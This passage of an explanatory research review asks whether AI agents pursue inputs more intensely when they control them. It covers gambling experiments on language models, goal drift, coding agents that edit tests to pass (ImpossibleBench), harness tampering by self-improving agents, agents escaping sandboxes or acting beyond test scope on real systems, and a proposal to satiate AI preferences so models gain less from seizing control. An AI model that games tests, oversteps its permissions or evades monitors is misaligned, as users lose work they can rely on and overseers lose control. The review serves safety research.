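Lee and colleagues then separated the freedom to pick a stake from the freedom to change it. They ran four versions of the game with Llama-3.1-8B:

| How the stake is chosen | Went bankrupt | Average bet | Bet again after first loss | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set at $70 | 2% | $67.80 | 18% | 1.0 |
| Model picks once, up to $70 | 5% | $36.60 | 45% | 1.9 |
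| Model picks each round, up to $70 | 85% | $30.90 | 100% | 15.9 |
| Model picks each round, up to $100 | 80% | $31.10 | 100% | 15.1 |

Picking the stake once made little difference, but being able to revise it raised the bankruptcy rate from 5% to 85%. Llama bet the least per round in the version where it went bankrupt most often. It bet about $68 per game with the set stake and $491 when it could revise the stake up to $70, estimated by multiplying the average bet by the average number of rounds. At a loss of 10% per dollar bet, it would lose an average of about $7 and $49 per game, respectively.

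The difference appeared in what Llama did after a loss, but the two rules gave it different choices at that point. If it lost a set stake of $70 in the first round, it had $30 left and could only stop or bet all of it. If it could revise the stake, it could bet $5 and keep $25. An agent whose taste for gambling had not changed might well refuse the $30 bet but accept the $5 one. It could then keep accepting small bets until it had lost everything.

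The set-stake results also come from limited play, since Llama bet in only 61 of those 100 games and bet again after a loss in about ten. A better test of the effect of a loss would give Llama the same history and balance under both rules, then offer it the same $10 bet.

An early version of the study tested four commercial models. After a run of losses, they kept playing 76–80% of the time but raised their bets, as a gambler trying to win back losses might, only 7–10% of the time. After wins, they kept playing 81–89% of the time, and they raised their bets more often as the wins continued, from 14.5% of the time after one win to 22% after five.

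The later version reports that models bet a larger share of their balance after a loss. The share can rise even when the bet doesn't, because a $20 bet is 20% of $100 but 25% of the $80 left after losing it. Llama's share also rose during games with chosen stakes, with an average correlation of 0.44 between the share and the round number, compared with 0.11 in games with fixed $10 bets. Some of the difference may be real escalation, but Llama's balance also fell much further in games with chosen stakes, which would raise the share by itself.

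### Targets that move

A second experiment tested whether models take more risk when they set their own goals. The models started with $100, and in each of up to 100 rounds they could invest or leave with their money. In the version for Llama and Gemma, the three investments offered a 10% chance of 9 times the stake, a 25% chance of 3.6 times or a 50% chance of 1.8 times. All three lost 10% of the stake on average and differed only in how widely the results varied.

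Half of the prompts told the model to set a target amount. Across the six models, the bankruptcy rate averaged 19% without this instruction and 36% with it. Nearly all of the increase came from the four commercial models, whose average rose from 24% to 48%. Llama's rate rose from 7.0% to 10.8%, and Gemma's hardly changed.

The models also raised their targets during play. By a strict count, they did so in 25–37% of games with the goal prompt, depending on the prompt and the group of models, and almost never without it. In one game, GPT-4o-mini doubled its money to $200 and then decided to aim for at least $500.

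A rising target can cause bankruptcy even if the model wants money no more than before. Suppose that a model keeps playing until it reaches a target of *T* dollars or has nothing left. Since the game loses money on average, the model can't expect to finish with more than the $100 it started with. Its chance *p* of reaching the target therefore obeys

*p* × *T* ≤ 100

With a target of $200, the model goes bankrupt at least half the time. If it raises the target to $500 whenever it reaches $200, it goes bankrupt at least 80% of the time. The instruction to set a target gives the model a reason to continue, and if it raises the target, reaching $200 is no longer a reason to stop.

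Choosing the stake mattered much less in this task, where the maximum bet had the largest effect. With set stakes, the average bankruptcy rate rose from 5.8% at a $10 maximum to 46.5% at $70. Letting the model choose its stake mostly made games longer, without sharply increasing bankruptcy. The slot-machine result may therefore depend on the details of that game, including a prompt that placed the model in a casino.

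### Reading risk and changing the bet

Lee and colleagues also looked inside Llama and Gemma for activity related to risky betting. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many simpler features, and trained a predictor on the 200 most relevant ones. After they removed the effects of the balance and the round number, the features explained about 17% of the variation in how much of its balance Gemma bet on the slot machine, and about 11% for Llama.

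The features correlate with the upcoming bet but do not control it. When the researchers pushed the models' activity along the direction the predictor relied on, the bets did not change.

They had more success with a direction built from the models' bets. They compared Gemma's activity in rounds where it had bet high for its balance and the round number with its activity in rounds where it had bet low, and did the same for Llama. Adding the difference to the activity in six consecutive layers made the models bet more than random changes of the same size did. Removing it cut Gemma's average bet from 6.6% of its balance to 2.8%, and Llama's from 21.1% to 15.9%. In Gemma, adding the direction had a somewhat larger effect after a loss than after a win.

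The direction therefore causally affects how much these models bet. Similar directions also influenced choices in other gambling tasks, but only partly. In Gemma, seven of ten tests gave the predicted result, one short of the pass mark the researchers had set in advance.

None of this shows that control over the stake strengthened anything inside the models. The researchers built the direction entirely from games in which the model chose its stakes, so they could not see whether activity along it was weaker when the model had no choice. They could test this by measuring that activity in both kinds of game, at the same balance and after the same results.

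### How far the addiction comparison goes

The rats with six hours of access to cocaine a day took more over the weeks even though the rules stayed the same, and similar rats worked harder for each dose. But the slot-machine study mainly compares games with different rules. Like the four-door test, it measures how often a model takes an option, not how much the model would give up to get it.

Choosing a stake is also an unusual kind of control over inputs. The model sets the size of the possible win or loss, but which one it sees is random. The stake affects future inputs mainly by changing how long the money lasts. The models' most direct control over inputs was the choice to play another round or stop, which they had under every rule.

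A single instruction could remove much of the behaviour. In a further test at the $70 maximum, the researchers told five of the models that the game lost money on average and that stopping at once would maximise expected value. The average gap between set and chosen stakes fell from 22.0 to 8.2 percentage points. The bankruptcy rate with chosen stakes fell from 32% to 2% in Gemini and from 15% to zero in Gemma. The two GPT models had no bankruptcies with or without the instruction.

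Llama was the exception, still going bankrupt in 47% of games, down from 82%. It may have had a stronger tendency to continue or been worse at applying the advice. Gemini and Gemma showed nothing comparable to the behavior of addicted rats, which keep seeking a drug despite punishment.

The other lines in the prompt also had a large effect. When four models chose their own stakes, bankruptcy rose from 11.5% with no added lines to 59.0% with all five. Among prompts with the same number of lines, bankruptcy was 5–8 percentage points lower for those that stated both the payout and the chance of winning. Lee and colleagues suggest that longer prompts gave models more material to justify taking risks. The models may also have treated several lines about targets, rewards and hidden patterns as a request to gamble.

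*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) raises a related objection in an audit of 43 studies. Half of the slot-machine prompts included a statement that there might be hidden patterns, which is the belief the experiment was testing for. The reasoning that Lee and colleagues scored as an illusion of control was most prominent with those prompts.

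A model in a casino scene could also be acting out a familiar story about a gambler, much as a model at the four doors might act out one about a drug. Schulz and Scheuber found that none of the audited studies of text-trained models had run a test that ruled out this kind of explanation. They propose asking models from other developers to predict an experiment's result from its materials. If those models predict it correctly, the result can't distinguish a shared psychological process from a continuation of familiar text.

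In one experiment, GPT-4 scored higher on an anxiety questionnaire after reading about traumatic events and lower after a relaxation exercise. Three models from other developers predicted the direction and size of both changes. Nobody seems to have run the same prediction test on the slot machine experiment. Bankruptcy rates would be a poor target, because a forecaster could work out from the rules alone that choosing stakes allows faster losses. Predicting whether a player will accept a particular bet after a particular loss would be more useful.

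### Newer models

All six models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and there seems to be no published replication on newer ones. The closest follow-up, *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (Dubedy, 2026), let GPT-4.1 choose its bets on three simulated slot machines. When prompted to act as a poor person with $50 who should take calculated risks, the model played an average of 37 out of 50 possible rounds. When given $10,000 and told to preserve its wealth, it nearly always stopped at once.

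The prompts changed the balance and the goal together, and no games had a fixed stake, so the experiment can't show what control over the stake contributed. It provides a little evidence against escalation. GPT-4.1 rated the risk in every round, and in the poor role its ratings had a correlation of only 0.03 with how long it had been playing.

Results from one model may be a poor guide to how its successors behave. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on single gambles. When a gamble could either win or lose money, model version accounted for about 73% of the variation in how often the models gambled.

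### Replaying another model's stakes

Lee and colleagues had no yoked group, in which each copy would play with stakes that another copy had chosen. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) shows that such a comparison is possible with language models. Pairs of identical copies of Qwen3-0.6B trained on the same prewritten answers and received the same number of rewards. One copy's rewards always followed a particular answer, while its partner's rewards were unrelated to the answers.

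The copy whose rewards depended on its answers later learned a new task faster in all 16 pairs. During early training, its average probability of giving the correct sequence rose by 8.7 percentage points more than the other copy's. The result isn't direct evidence about preferences, because the difference was in learning speed and neither copy chose its answers. It does show that control, in the sense of rewards that depend on actions, can change a model's weights in a way that affects later learning.

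A similar test for the slot machine could measure how bad a bet the model will accept:

1. Before play, the experimenter lowers the payout until the model refuses a $10 bet.
2. One copy chooses its stakes for 20 rounds. A second copy sees the same stakes and results, but software chooses the stakes.
3. The experimenter resets both balances to $100 and repeats the measurement.

With a 30% chance of winning, a $10 bet loses $2.50 on average if the payout is 2.5 times the stake, and $4 if it is twice the stake. If both copies initially refused payouts below 2.5 times the stake, and only the copy that had chosen its stakes later accepted twice the stake, choosing probably increased the average loss it would accept to play.

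Because the model's weights are fixed, control over the stakes can change its later choices only through what the transcript contains, such as the model's own reasons for betting or a line stating who chose the stake. If the experimenter pasted the first copy's complete transcript into a new copy, the new copy would accept each bet with the same probability, although it had never chosen a stake.

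## Agents with tools, memory and write access

A model playing the slot machine could change its later inputs only through its balance and the length of the game. A coding agent has far more control over what it sees. It reads files it wrote earlier, reads the results of searches it chose, and sees test results for code it edited. Some agents can also rewrite the software that runs them.

### How outputs become inputs

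A language model only produces text. Its harness treats some of that text as commands, carries them out and adds the results to the model's context, the text the model reads before producing more. Each command therefore changes what the model reads next, and a long task can involve hundreds of commands.

How long the change lasts depends on where the agent writes:

| What the agent writes | How it returns as input | What removes the effect |
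|---|---|---|
| Messages and commands | The model rereads them at every step | Starting a new session |
| Files, notes and long-term memory | The agent opens them, or the harness loads them into later sessions | Deleting them |
| Its own harness | The edited software runs later versions of the agent | Restoring the old software |
| Its own training data | Training changes the model's weights | Restoring the old weights |

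Only the last row changes the model itself. In the others, the same model is reading different text or running inside different software.

### Tweets that grow more toxic

Pan, Jones and colleagues (2024) studied the shortest-lived of these effects in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*. In-context reward hacking occurs when a model pursues its objective in unintended ways while in use, without further training. In one experiment, a model wrote tweets meant to attract engagement, then repeatedly rewrote them with its earlier tweets as input. The tweets became more engaging and more toxic.

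In another experiment, agents using simulated tools ran into errors. For example, an agent asked to pay a bill from an account with too little money might get around the error by moving the user's savings without permission.

The models are several generations old, but the experiments show how a loop can produce extreme behaviour from an unchanged preference. The model received the same objective in every round, but by the tenth it was revising a tweet it had already made more provocative nine times.

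The rise in toxicity also doesn't show that the model valued engagement more. The objective mentioned only engagement, so toxicity carried no penalty. To test for intensification, an experimenter could subtract points for toxic language and measure, before and after the ten rounds, the largest penalty the model would accept for a given gain in engagement.

### Goal drift in long runs

A long record can also pull an agent away from its objective. Arike and colleagues measured this "goal drift" in a simulated investment fund (*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, 2025). They instructed the agent either to maximise profit or to minimise emissions, goals that required different stocks. Over the run, news and messages from stakeholders pushed it towards the other goal. Every agent they tested drifted more in long runs that combined this pressure with a need to adapt. In runs of more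 than 100,000 tokens (word fragments), they found evidence that agents become more prone to copying patterns in the text as it grows longer.

Newer models drift much less under the same pressure. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. They scored drift from 0 to 1. If an agent has invested all its money, the score is the share of that money in stocks that serve the wrong goal. Over 30 rounds, GPT-4o-mini drifted, while the newer models stayed at zero apart from small fluctuations.

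Menon and colleagues then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted for 30 rounds. The standard versions of Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept the bad investments and generally added to them. Models that reason before answering did better, though only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal.

This is close to the passive half of a yoked comparison. The models that took over had no control over the first 30 rounds, but some continued in the direction the record showed. A record of drift can therefore influence an agent that didn't produce it. The active half was missing because the newer models hardly ever drifted on their own.

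Part of the measured drift was also inertia. In a version where the goal changed partway through, many models put new money into the right stocks but did not sell the wrong ones they already held, so their drift scores stayed above zero even though their new choices were correct. GPT-5-mini struggled to follow the goal perfectly until the instructions said explicitly that its budget included the stocks it already owned, after which it did so consistently. If a growing preference for low-emission stocks had caused its errors, clarifying the budget should not have corrected them so easily.

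### Models in conversation with themselves

The tweets and investments came with an objective and news from outside. Anthropic removed nearly all of this in a test for the Claude Opus 4 system card (2025), its report on the model's capabilities and risks. Two copies of the model talked to each other with minimal instructions, so almost everything each one read came from the same model.

In 90–100% of the conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and their own existence. Most conversations then turned to effusive gratitude and spiritual themes, and by 30 turns the copies were often using Sanskrit or strings of emoji, or saying almost nothing. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor because the conversations tended to reach this state from many starting points.

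A small, constant tendency is enough to explain a large change over 30 turns. If each copy replies with 10% more warmth than it just received, the conversation will be about 17 times as warm after 30 replies, even though the rule never changes. The rule would have much less effect in a conversation with a person, because most people don't answer every warm message with a warmer one.

Anthropic saw the same themes in some tests where the models had been given specific tasks or roles, including harmful ones. About 13% of those conversations reached the spiritual state within 50 turns. These cases come closer to showing that the model would give something up to reach that state, since it left its assigned task. But the test attached no penalty to leaving, and a conversation may drift to any topic once there is nothing left to do on the task.

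Later models differ widely in how strongly their own past output influences them. Menon and colleagues had each model pursue profit for 15 rounds, then rewrote its original instructions to make low emissions the goal. The rest of the record, which the model had produced, still showed it pursuing profit. GPT models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched to the new goal, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to.

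Menon and colleagues ran this test because earlier research suggested that models can recognise and favour their own writing. The result fits that idea, but the models may instead have simply copied whatever the record showed. Menon and colleagues could separate these explanations by giving each model a record of another model pursuing profit in the same 15 rounds.

### Tests that the agent can see or edit

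Programmers check code with tests, which run the code and compare the result with the expected one. A coding agent that can edit the tests can make bad code pass. This tampering happens while the agent is in use, whereas the agents that moved blocks or inflated their own grades tampered with a reward that was training them.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often agents cheat on coding tests that can't be passed honestly. They took 349 tasks from real software projects and changed the tests to contradict the written description of what the code should do. They told the agents to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if the tests were wrong. An agent could pass only by breaking these instructions, so its pass rate measured how often it cheated.

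The agents normally had full access to the tests. When the tests contradicted themselves, GPT-5 cheated on 54% of tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 on 50% and o3 on 49%. When a test contained one wrong answer, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks.

Zhong and colleagues then varied the agents' access to the tests. When the tests were hidden, cheating fell to near zero, but the agents also did worse on ordinary tasks. When the agents could read the tests but not change them, ordinary performance recovered, and the agents cheated less than with write access but more than with hidden tests. Read-only access reduced cheating particularly well in Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests. The OpenAI models used a wider range of methods, some of which only required reading the tests.

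The fall to near zero shows that the agents needed to see the tests to cheat. It is weak evidence of how much they wanted to pass, because even an agent with a strong desire to pass can't fit its code to a test it has never seen. The read-only condition is slightly more informative on that question, because some agents that could no longer edit the tests still passed in other ways.

Changing the prompt also reduced cheating without reducing access. On a set of shorter problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under the loosest of four prompts and 1% of the time under the strictest, which told it to stop if it found a faulty test. For o3, the rate fell from over 85% to 33%.

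Cheating also fell when agents had an acceptable alternative. On the larger tasks, Zhong and colleagues let agents end a run by asking for human help. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Opus 4.1's changed much less. The agents could still cheat, so the setup was a little like offering a cocaine-trained rat a sweet drink as an alternative to cocaine. The cheating rates measured without the alternative overstated how strongly the OpenAI models would pursue a pass.

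Feedback had a smaller effect. Letting the agents submit again after seeing which tests had failed raised their average cheating rate from 33% to 38%, and their success on ordinary tasks from 80% to 83%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that agents may be more inclined to cheat after honest attempts fail. But more attempts would have raised the rate even if that inclination had not grown. The rate would rise by five points if, of every 100 runs that did not succeed in cheating the first time, 7 or 8 did so later.

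The agents also cheated more on tasks that were easier in their original form. A more likely explanation than frustration is that an agent needs to understand the code to cheat successfully, so more of its attempts work on easy tasks. If frustration were the main cause, the agents should have cheated more on harder tasks.

### Edits that outlast the session

An edited test usually affects one task, but a self-improving agent can make changes that carry over to every later task. This is because it repeatedly rewrites its own harness, tries each new version and keeps those that score well. Its language model generally stays the same.

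In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) looked for changes that made a self-improving system appear better without improving its abilities, or that broke rules such as those on permissions and record-keeping. They examined published runs of four self-improving systems and of ScientistOne, an automated researcher that edits its workspace but not its own harness. An iteration is one round of changes, and a finding is one suspected case of tampering.

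| System | Iterations with a finding | Findings per iteration | Findings still present in the final best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | Could not be traced |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| DGM | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

The language model that made these judgements makes mistakes. When Wang, Zhang and Shao planted known cases in real code, the model found 75% of the tampering but also flagged 6% of the harmless edits. An iteration with ten such edits would have nearly an even chance of at least one false alarm. The harmless edits in that test closely resembled tampering, so the error rate on ordinary code is probably lower. The exact percentages are still uncertain, and the large differences between systems are more reliable.

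HyperAgents and DGM ran for 80–100 iterations. Findings from the first ten sometimes survived to the final agent, but most did not. HyperAgents produced 425 findings, and a rough calculation from the length of its runs suggests that about 6% were still present in a final best agent. We would need the survival rate of harmless edits to know whether selection favoured tampering.

### Accumulating and compounding

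Bad edits accumulate if the agent keeps them, but they compound only if existing ones make new ones more likely. An agent that makes an average of 0.1 bad edits per round and keeps them all will have an average of 5 after 50 rounds. If each bad edit it has kept also adds 0.05 to the average number of new ones per round, perhaps because it weakens a check, the average total after 50 rounds is about 21.

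After ten rounds, the two cases are hard to tell apart, with averages of 1.0 and about 1.3. The audit shows that tampering accumulated in the two long-running systems. Showing that it compounded would require evidence that the rate of new tampering rises with the amount already present.

Neither pattern requires the model's preference for a high score to have strengthened. Wang, Zhang and Shao defined tampering by the change in the code, regardless of the model's intent or whether the change helped it, so some findings may be careless mistakes. Selection could also preserve an edit that happens to inflate the score, much as the outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' experiments preserved recommenders that changed their audience. In HyperAgents, 59% of the findings were in the part of the harness that evaluates results, where such an edit would be most likely to help a version survive.

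An experimenter could check by moving the model from its final harness back to the first one. If the weights have not changed, any new tendency to tamper should disappear.

### Agents that learn from their own experience

Memory can have similar effects without any change to the harness. According to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), an agent may store interactions that received good feedback and retrieve the ones most similar to a new request as a guide, so its past successes become part of its input. If users responded well when the agent skipped a safety check, retrieving those interactions may lead it to skip the check again.

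Shao, Ren and colleagues named such changes "misevolution" in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025). They found that agents could become less safe by training on their own output, accumulating memories, making tools or rearranging the steps of their work. Self-training weakened safety even when the training data contained nothing explicitly unsafe. Adding a seemingly harmless step that combined several answers could also raise the rate of unsafe behaviour.

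They suspect that agents with memory rely too heavily on past experience without considering whether it fits the new case. If so, the underlying preference would be unchanged, and deleting the memory should restore the old behaviour.

Self-training is different because it changes the weights. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) describes how a model that trains on its own data can forget its safety training and carry out harmful instructions it used to refuse. This is a lasting change in what the agent does when given the same options. But the agent may not want to complete the task more strongly than before, and may just care less about the reasons to refuse.

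Most of the danger that preferences will intensify could come from training on narrow data, whoever produced it, rather than from the agent's control over its inputs. This could be tested by having one copy of the agent generate, select and train on its own data, then training a second, yoked copy on the same data in the same order. If the copies started out identical, they would end up with the same weights apart from random variation, so any effect of control could only come through the choice of data.

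### The same openings, used less often

In Anthropic's tests of its own models, newer and more capable models took less than an older one, so write access and tools do not inevitably lead agents to take more. The tests put an agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can reach, with deliberate weaknesses in the barrier. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5.

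*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an evaluation that Anthropic built to measure whether agents escape their sandboxes. The agent receives a routine task, and something outside the sandbox would help it finish. According to a Chinese news report, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), the test has 26 kinds of flawed sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios, all inside a second, secure sandbox. The task may sound urgent or invite a search, but it never gives the agent permission to leave.

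Siren counts reaching outside separately from using what is there, and classes use as misaligned when the model has no reasonable claim to permission. Mythos 5 did this in 25.8% of scenarios, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%, and the newest models in 0.6–1.6%. The newest models still found and tested openings, and they reached outside or tried to in 21–32% of scenarios.

This comparison shows that a model's training can matter more than how much opportunity it has, but because it compares different models, it doesn't show how any one model changes after gaining access. Anthropic is not sure what caused the improvement, but thinks training examples and environments that taught models to respect boundaries may have contributed.

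Siren also tested the same models under different instructions. When the prompt described the sandbox, stated its limits and told the agent to stop and report if it lacked permission, models reached outside it 68–96% less often, and the newest did so in about 2% of scenarios or fewer. The weaknesses and the bait were still present. An agent with an intense desire for the outside resource should have been harder to deter with a few sentences, as Llama was when an instruction explained that the slot machine lost money.

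The low rates may not carry over to ordinary use, because an agent may behave well when it recognises that it is being tested. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

In tests by UK AISI, Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, and its usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations.

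Anthropic separately found four cases in which Claude models entered real systems during its own security exercises. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that they had ignored evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. As far as the assessment shows, the models were still trying to complete their assigned exercise. The accidental connection gave them more systems to attack, which was enough to cause harm without a stronger desire to succeed.

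### Deciding what an agent may write

There is a case for restricting an agent's access even if its preferences don't intensify, because an agent with the same preferences can do more damage when it has more ways to act on them. But restrictions have drawbacks, and the evidence suggests where they are most worthwhile.

Developers should give agents the least access to whatever determines how people judge their work. Making tests read-only stops a coding agent from cheating in the most direct way, by editing them, and keeps most of the benefit of letting it see them. Hiding the tests is safer but makes honest work harder. Developers can combine the two by letting the agent practise on visible tests and judging the result on hidden ones.

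Monitoring an agent that has full access is a weaker safeguard than restricting its access. When Zhong and colleagues had language models review transcripts of successful cheating, the reviewers caught 86–89% of cases on the short problems but only 42–65% on the larger ones. In one missed case, the reviewer accepted the agent's explanation that it was preserving compatibility with older software.

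If a self-improving agent runs for 100 rounds, a bad edit in round 5 can affect 95 later rounds, while the same edit in round 95 can affect only 5. Developers should therefore check the earliest changes most carefully, even though the agent has done little that looks important by then. They should also keep every old version, so that they can remove a bad edit along with whatever the agent built on it.

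An agent with long-term memory needs a rule for what to store. If it stores whatever earned good feedback, it will collect examples of pleasing people, including some where it should have refused. Storing only independently checked results would reduce this problem but leave the agent with less to learn from. Self-training needs more caution, because screening the data for harmful content does not prevent a loss of safety. Shao, Ren and colleagues propose a short round of safety training afterwards, and a developer could repeat the original refusal tests before using the new weights.

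Clear permissions and an easy way to stop take little effort by comparison, and produced some of the largest reductions in both ImpossibleBench and Siren. In Siren, combining stated rules with a tool for reporting weaknesses and an automatic check on each command cut misaligned use to 0.1% for Mythos 5 and to zero for the other five models. Anthropic adds that these measures do not replace repairing the sandbox.

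## When control over inputs weakens pursuit

In Anthropic's sandbox tests, newer models took less than an older one, probably because their training had changed. An agent can also take less because of satiation. If each further unit of an input is worth less than the last, an agent with an easy supply soon has as much as it wants and can turn to other aims.

Suppose an agent has 10 hours to divide between a task and its favourite input. An hour on the task is worth 2 to the agent. Each of the first 3 units of the input is worth 5, and any more are worth nothing. At first the agent needs 2 hours to find a unit. Then it gains control and can make one in half an hour. The table compares this agent with one whose reward has no cap.

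| | Hours on the input | Units obtained | Hours on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped, before control | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Capped, with control | 1.5 | 3 | 8.5 |
| No cap, before control | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| No cap, with control | 10 | 20 | 0 |

Control more than doubles the time the capped agent spends on the task, but its preference for the units has not weakened. It would still give up 2.5 hours of the task for its first unit, and it would give up nothing for a fourth.

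### Reward as movement towards a set point

The cap in this example is arbitrary. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive diminishing value from the needs of an animal's body. Each variable that the body regulates, such as temperature or glucose, has an ideal level called a set point. The animal's "drive" measures how far its body is from all of its set points:

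*D* = (Σ |*s*<sub>*i*</sub> − *h*<sub>*i*</sub>|<sup>*n*</sup>)<sup>1/*m*</sup>

Here *h*<sub>*i*</sub> is the current level of variable *i*, *s*<sub>*i*</sub> is its set point, and *n* and *m* are constants with *n* > *m* > 1. The reward from eating or drinking is how much it reduces the drive.

When *n* is 4 and *m* is 2, the drive from a single need is the square of the shortfall. An animal that is 4 units short of food gets a reward of 7 from the first unit, then 5, 3 and 1 from the next three. It stops there because a fifth unit would take it past the set point and give a reward of −1.

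One need also lowers the value of meeting another. If the same animal is 4 units short of water as well, its first unit of food is worth only about 4.3. Drinking would raise that to 7, so satisfying one need makes the animal pursue the other more strongly.

An animal in this model gets no net reward from making itself hungry in order to eat. The penalty for losing a unit of food is as large as the reward for regaining it, and the reward counts for less because it comes later. Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that maximises its total discounted reward also minimises its discounted distance from the set points. The curious agents at the random screen had no such limit, because every press of the button gave the same reward.

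The model also explains why pursuit can rise before it falls. In an earlier experiment that Keramati and Gutkin simulate, thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. The experimenters then disconnected the green key and made a new yellow key deliver the water. Pecking at the yellow key increased as the animals learned what it did, then died away as they drank enough, so an observer who stopped watching at the peak might have reported escalation.

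For another group, the yellow key sent the same amount of water directly to the stomach, and these animals never came to like it. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals use taste and other sensations to estimate how much an input will satisfy them. Saccharin makes this estimate too high because it tastes nourishing but has no calories, so it can remain attractive without reducing the need that makes it attractive.

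### Granting cheap preferences

*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (Redwood Research, 2026) proposes making AI systems safer by satiating some of their preferences. Developers would satisfy nearly any preference that takes few resources to satisfy, even an unintended one, as long as they don't catch the model undermining their control.

The main candidate is a model that wants a high score from its grader. Developers could satisfy this preference by giving the model a high score after each task. If the model wants the score to count in training, they could calculate an update to its weights and never deploy the updated model.

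Satiation could work only on a model that is aiming for reward. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, points out that a model can hack its reward without seeking it, like a program that steers a boat in circles to collect points but has no concept of reward. Giving the program free points would not change its habit. Redwood Research similarly expects that training will have made some reward hacking a habit that satiation can't remove.

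In the proposal, such preferences are like hunger. Hunger did not evolve to make people good, but it is compatible with being good as long as people can eat. Almost anyone would lie or steal if they had no other way to get food, so stable societies try to give people honest ways to get it.

Withholding food might work better when the trainer controls the food and can see what the dog does, because a hungry dog will then obey. If the trainer is out of sight or food has spilled nearby, a hungry dog is less useful than a fed one. AI safety research is more like the second case, because people often can't check whether the work is good, and a model seeking a high score may find easier ways to get one.

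Redwood Research expects a model to have less to gain from seizing control if developers already satisfy its preferences, and more to lose if they catch it misbehaving and stop. The model might also reveal its unintended preferences more readily. If its motives are mostly helpful, those motives should have more influence once its score is secure.

The alternative is to punish misbehaviour whenever developers notice it. This can select for misbehaviour they don't notice, as it did with the agent that learned to shift blocks back and forth without triggering a detector.

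### Finding how much is enough

Developers would need to know how much to give. Redwood Research proposes the following test:

1. They choose a task like those the model will do in use.
2. They fix a neutral outcome that the model gets if they catch it misbehaving, such as no payment.
3. They choose a probability, such as 99%.
4. They look for a guaranteed payment that the model values about as much as a 99% chance of the cheap outcome it wants most, with the neutral outcome otherwise.

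They would then make this payment after every task in which the model appears to cooperate, perhaps with a small bonus for good work.

Suppose a model wants money and developers are willing to spend up to $1,000. If the model values each dollar equally up to $50 and has no use for more, a guaranteed $49.50 is worth as much to it as a 99% chance of $1,000. If it values every dollar equally up to $1,000, the developers would have to guarantee $990 to match that chance. The test therefore measures how quickly the preference satiates, not how much of some other good the model would give up for the money.

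If all of the model's unintended preferences are easy to satisfy, it should not try to seize control unless its chance of success exceeds 0.99 times its confidence that the developers will keep their promise to satisfy them. A model that is 90% confident would need about an 89% chance of success, while one that is 50% confident would need just under 50%. Broken promises would therefore be dangerous, because they would lower the model's confidence. A model that overestimates its abilities might also try too soon.

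The test doesn't work for everything a model might want. Developers can't run repeated experiments on a model's wish to have its weights stored permanently, because in the end they will either store them or not. They also can't easily grant a wish to influence the weights of future models.

### Less effort, or worse aims

People who commented on drafts of the proposal disagreed most about whether a satisfied model would still work hard. If the guaranteed payment gives the model 99% of what it could get, a bonus can add only 1%. If a tenth attempt to fix some code takes effort equivalent to a 2% loss, a satisfied model will stop after nine, while one that gets nothing unless it succeeds may well continue.

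Redwood Research replies that developers can measure any loss of effort before deploying a model widely, and that a little training might correct it. It adds that a model aiming only for reward should still work hard for the last 1% of it. If the model works less hard, it probably isn't single-minded enough to seize control to get reward either. This is a reason to worry less about such a model, but also to expect less benefit from satisfying it.

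The remedy has its own risk, because training a model to work hard despite its guaranteed payment might make it care more about the bonus or leave it dissatisfied with any cheap payment. Redwood Research calls this "hedonic adaptation" and accepts that a trade-off between safety and effort may be unavoidable.

A more serious objection is that satisfying an AI model's wish for a high score could leave it freer to pursue power, just as drinking makes a hungry animal pursue food more strongly in Keramati and Gutkin's model. Redwood Research gives the example of a model with 90% of its motives easy to satisfy and 10% ambitious. Once it has satisfied the easy ones, its remaining motives are almost entirely ambitious, although it could still lose what developers offer it if they catch it misbehaving.

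Redwood Research agrees that this could sometimes be a decisive reason not to satisfy a model. Developers would need good evidence that nearly all of the model's unintended preferences take few resources to satisfy, which is harder than finding a few that do. The case for satiation is therefore strongest for a model that is too weak to seize control but does important safety work carelessly because it is pursuing a high score.

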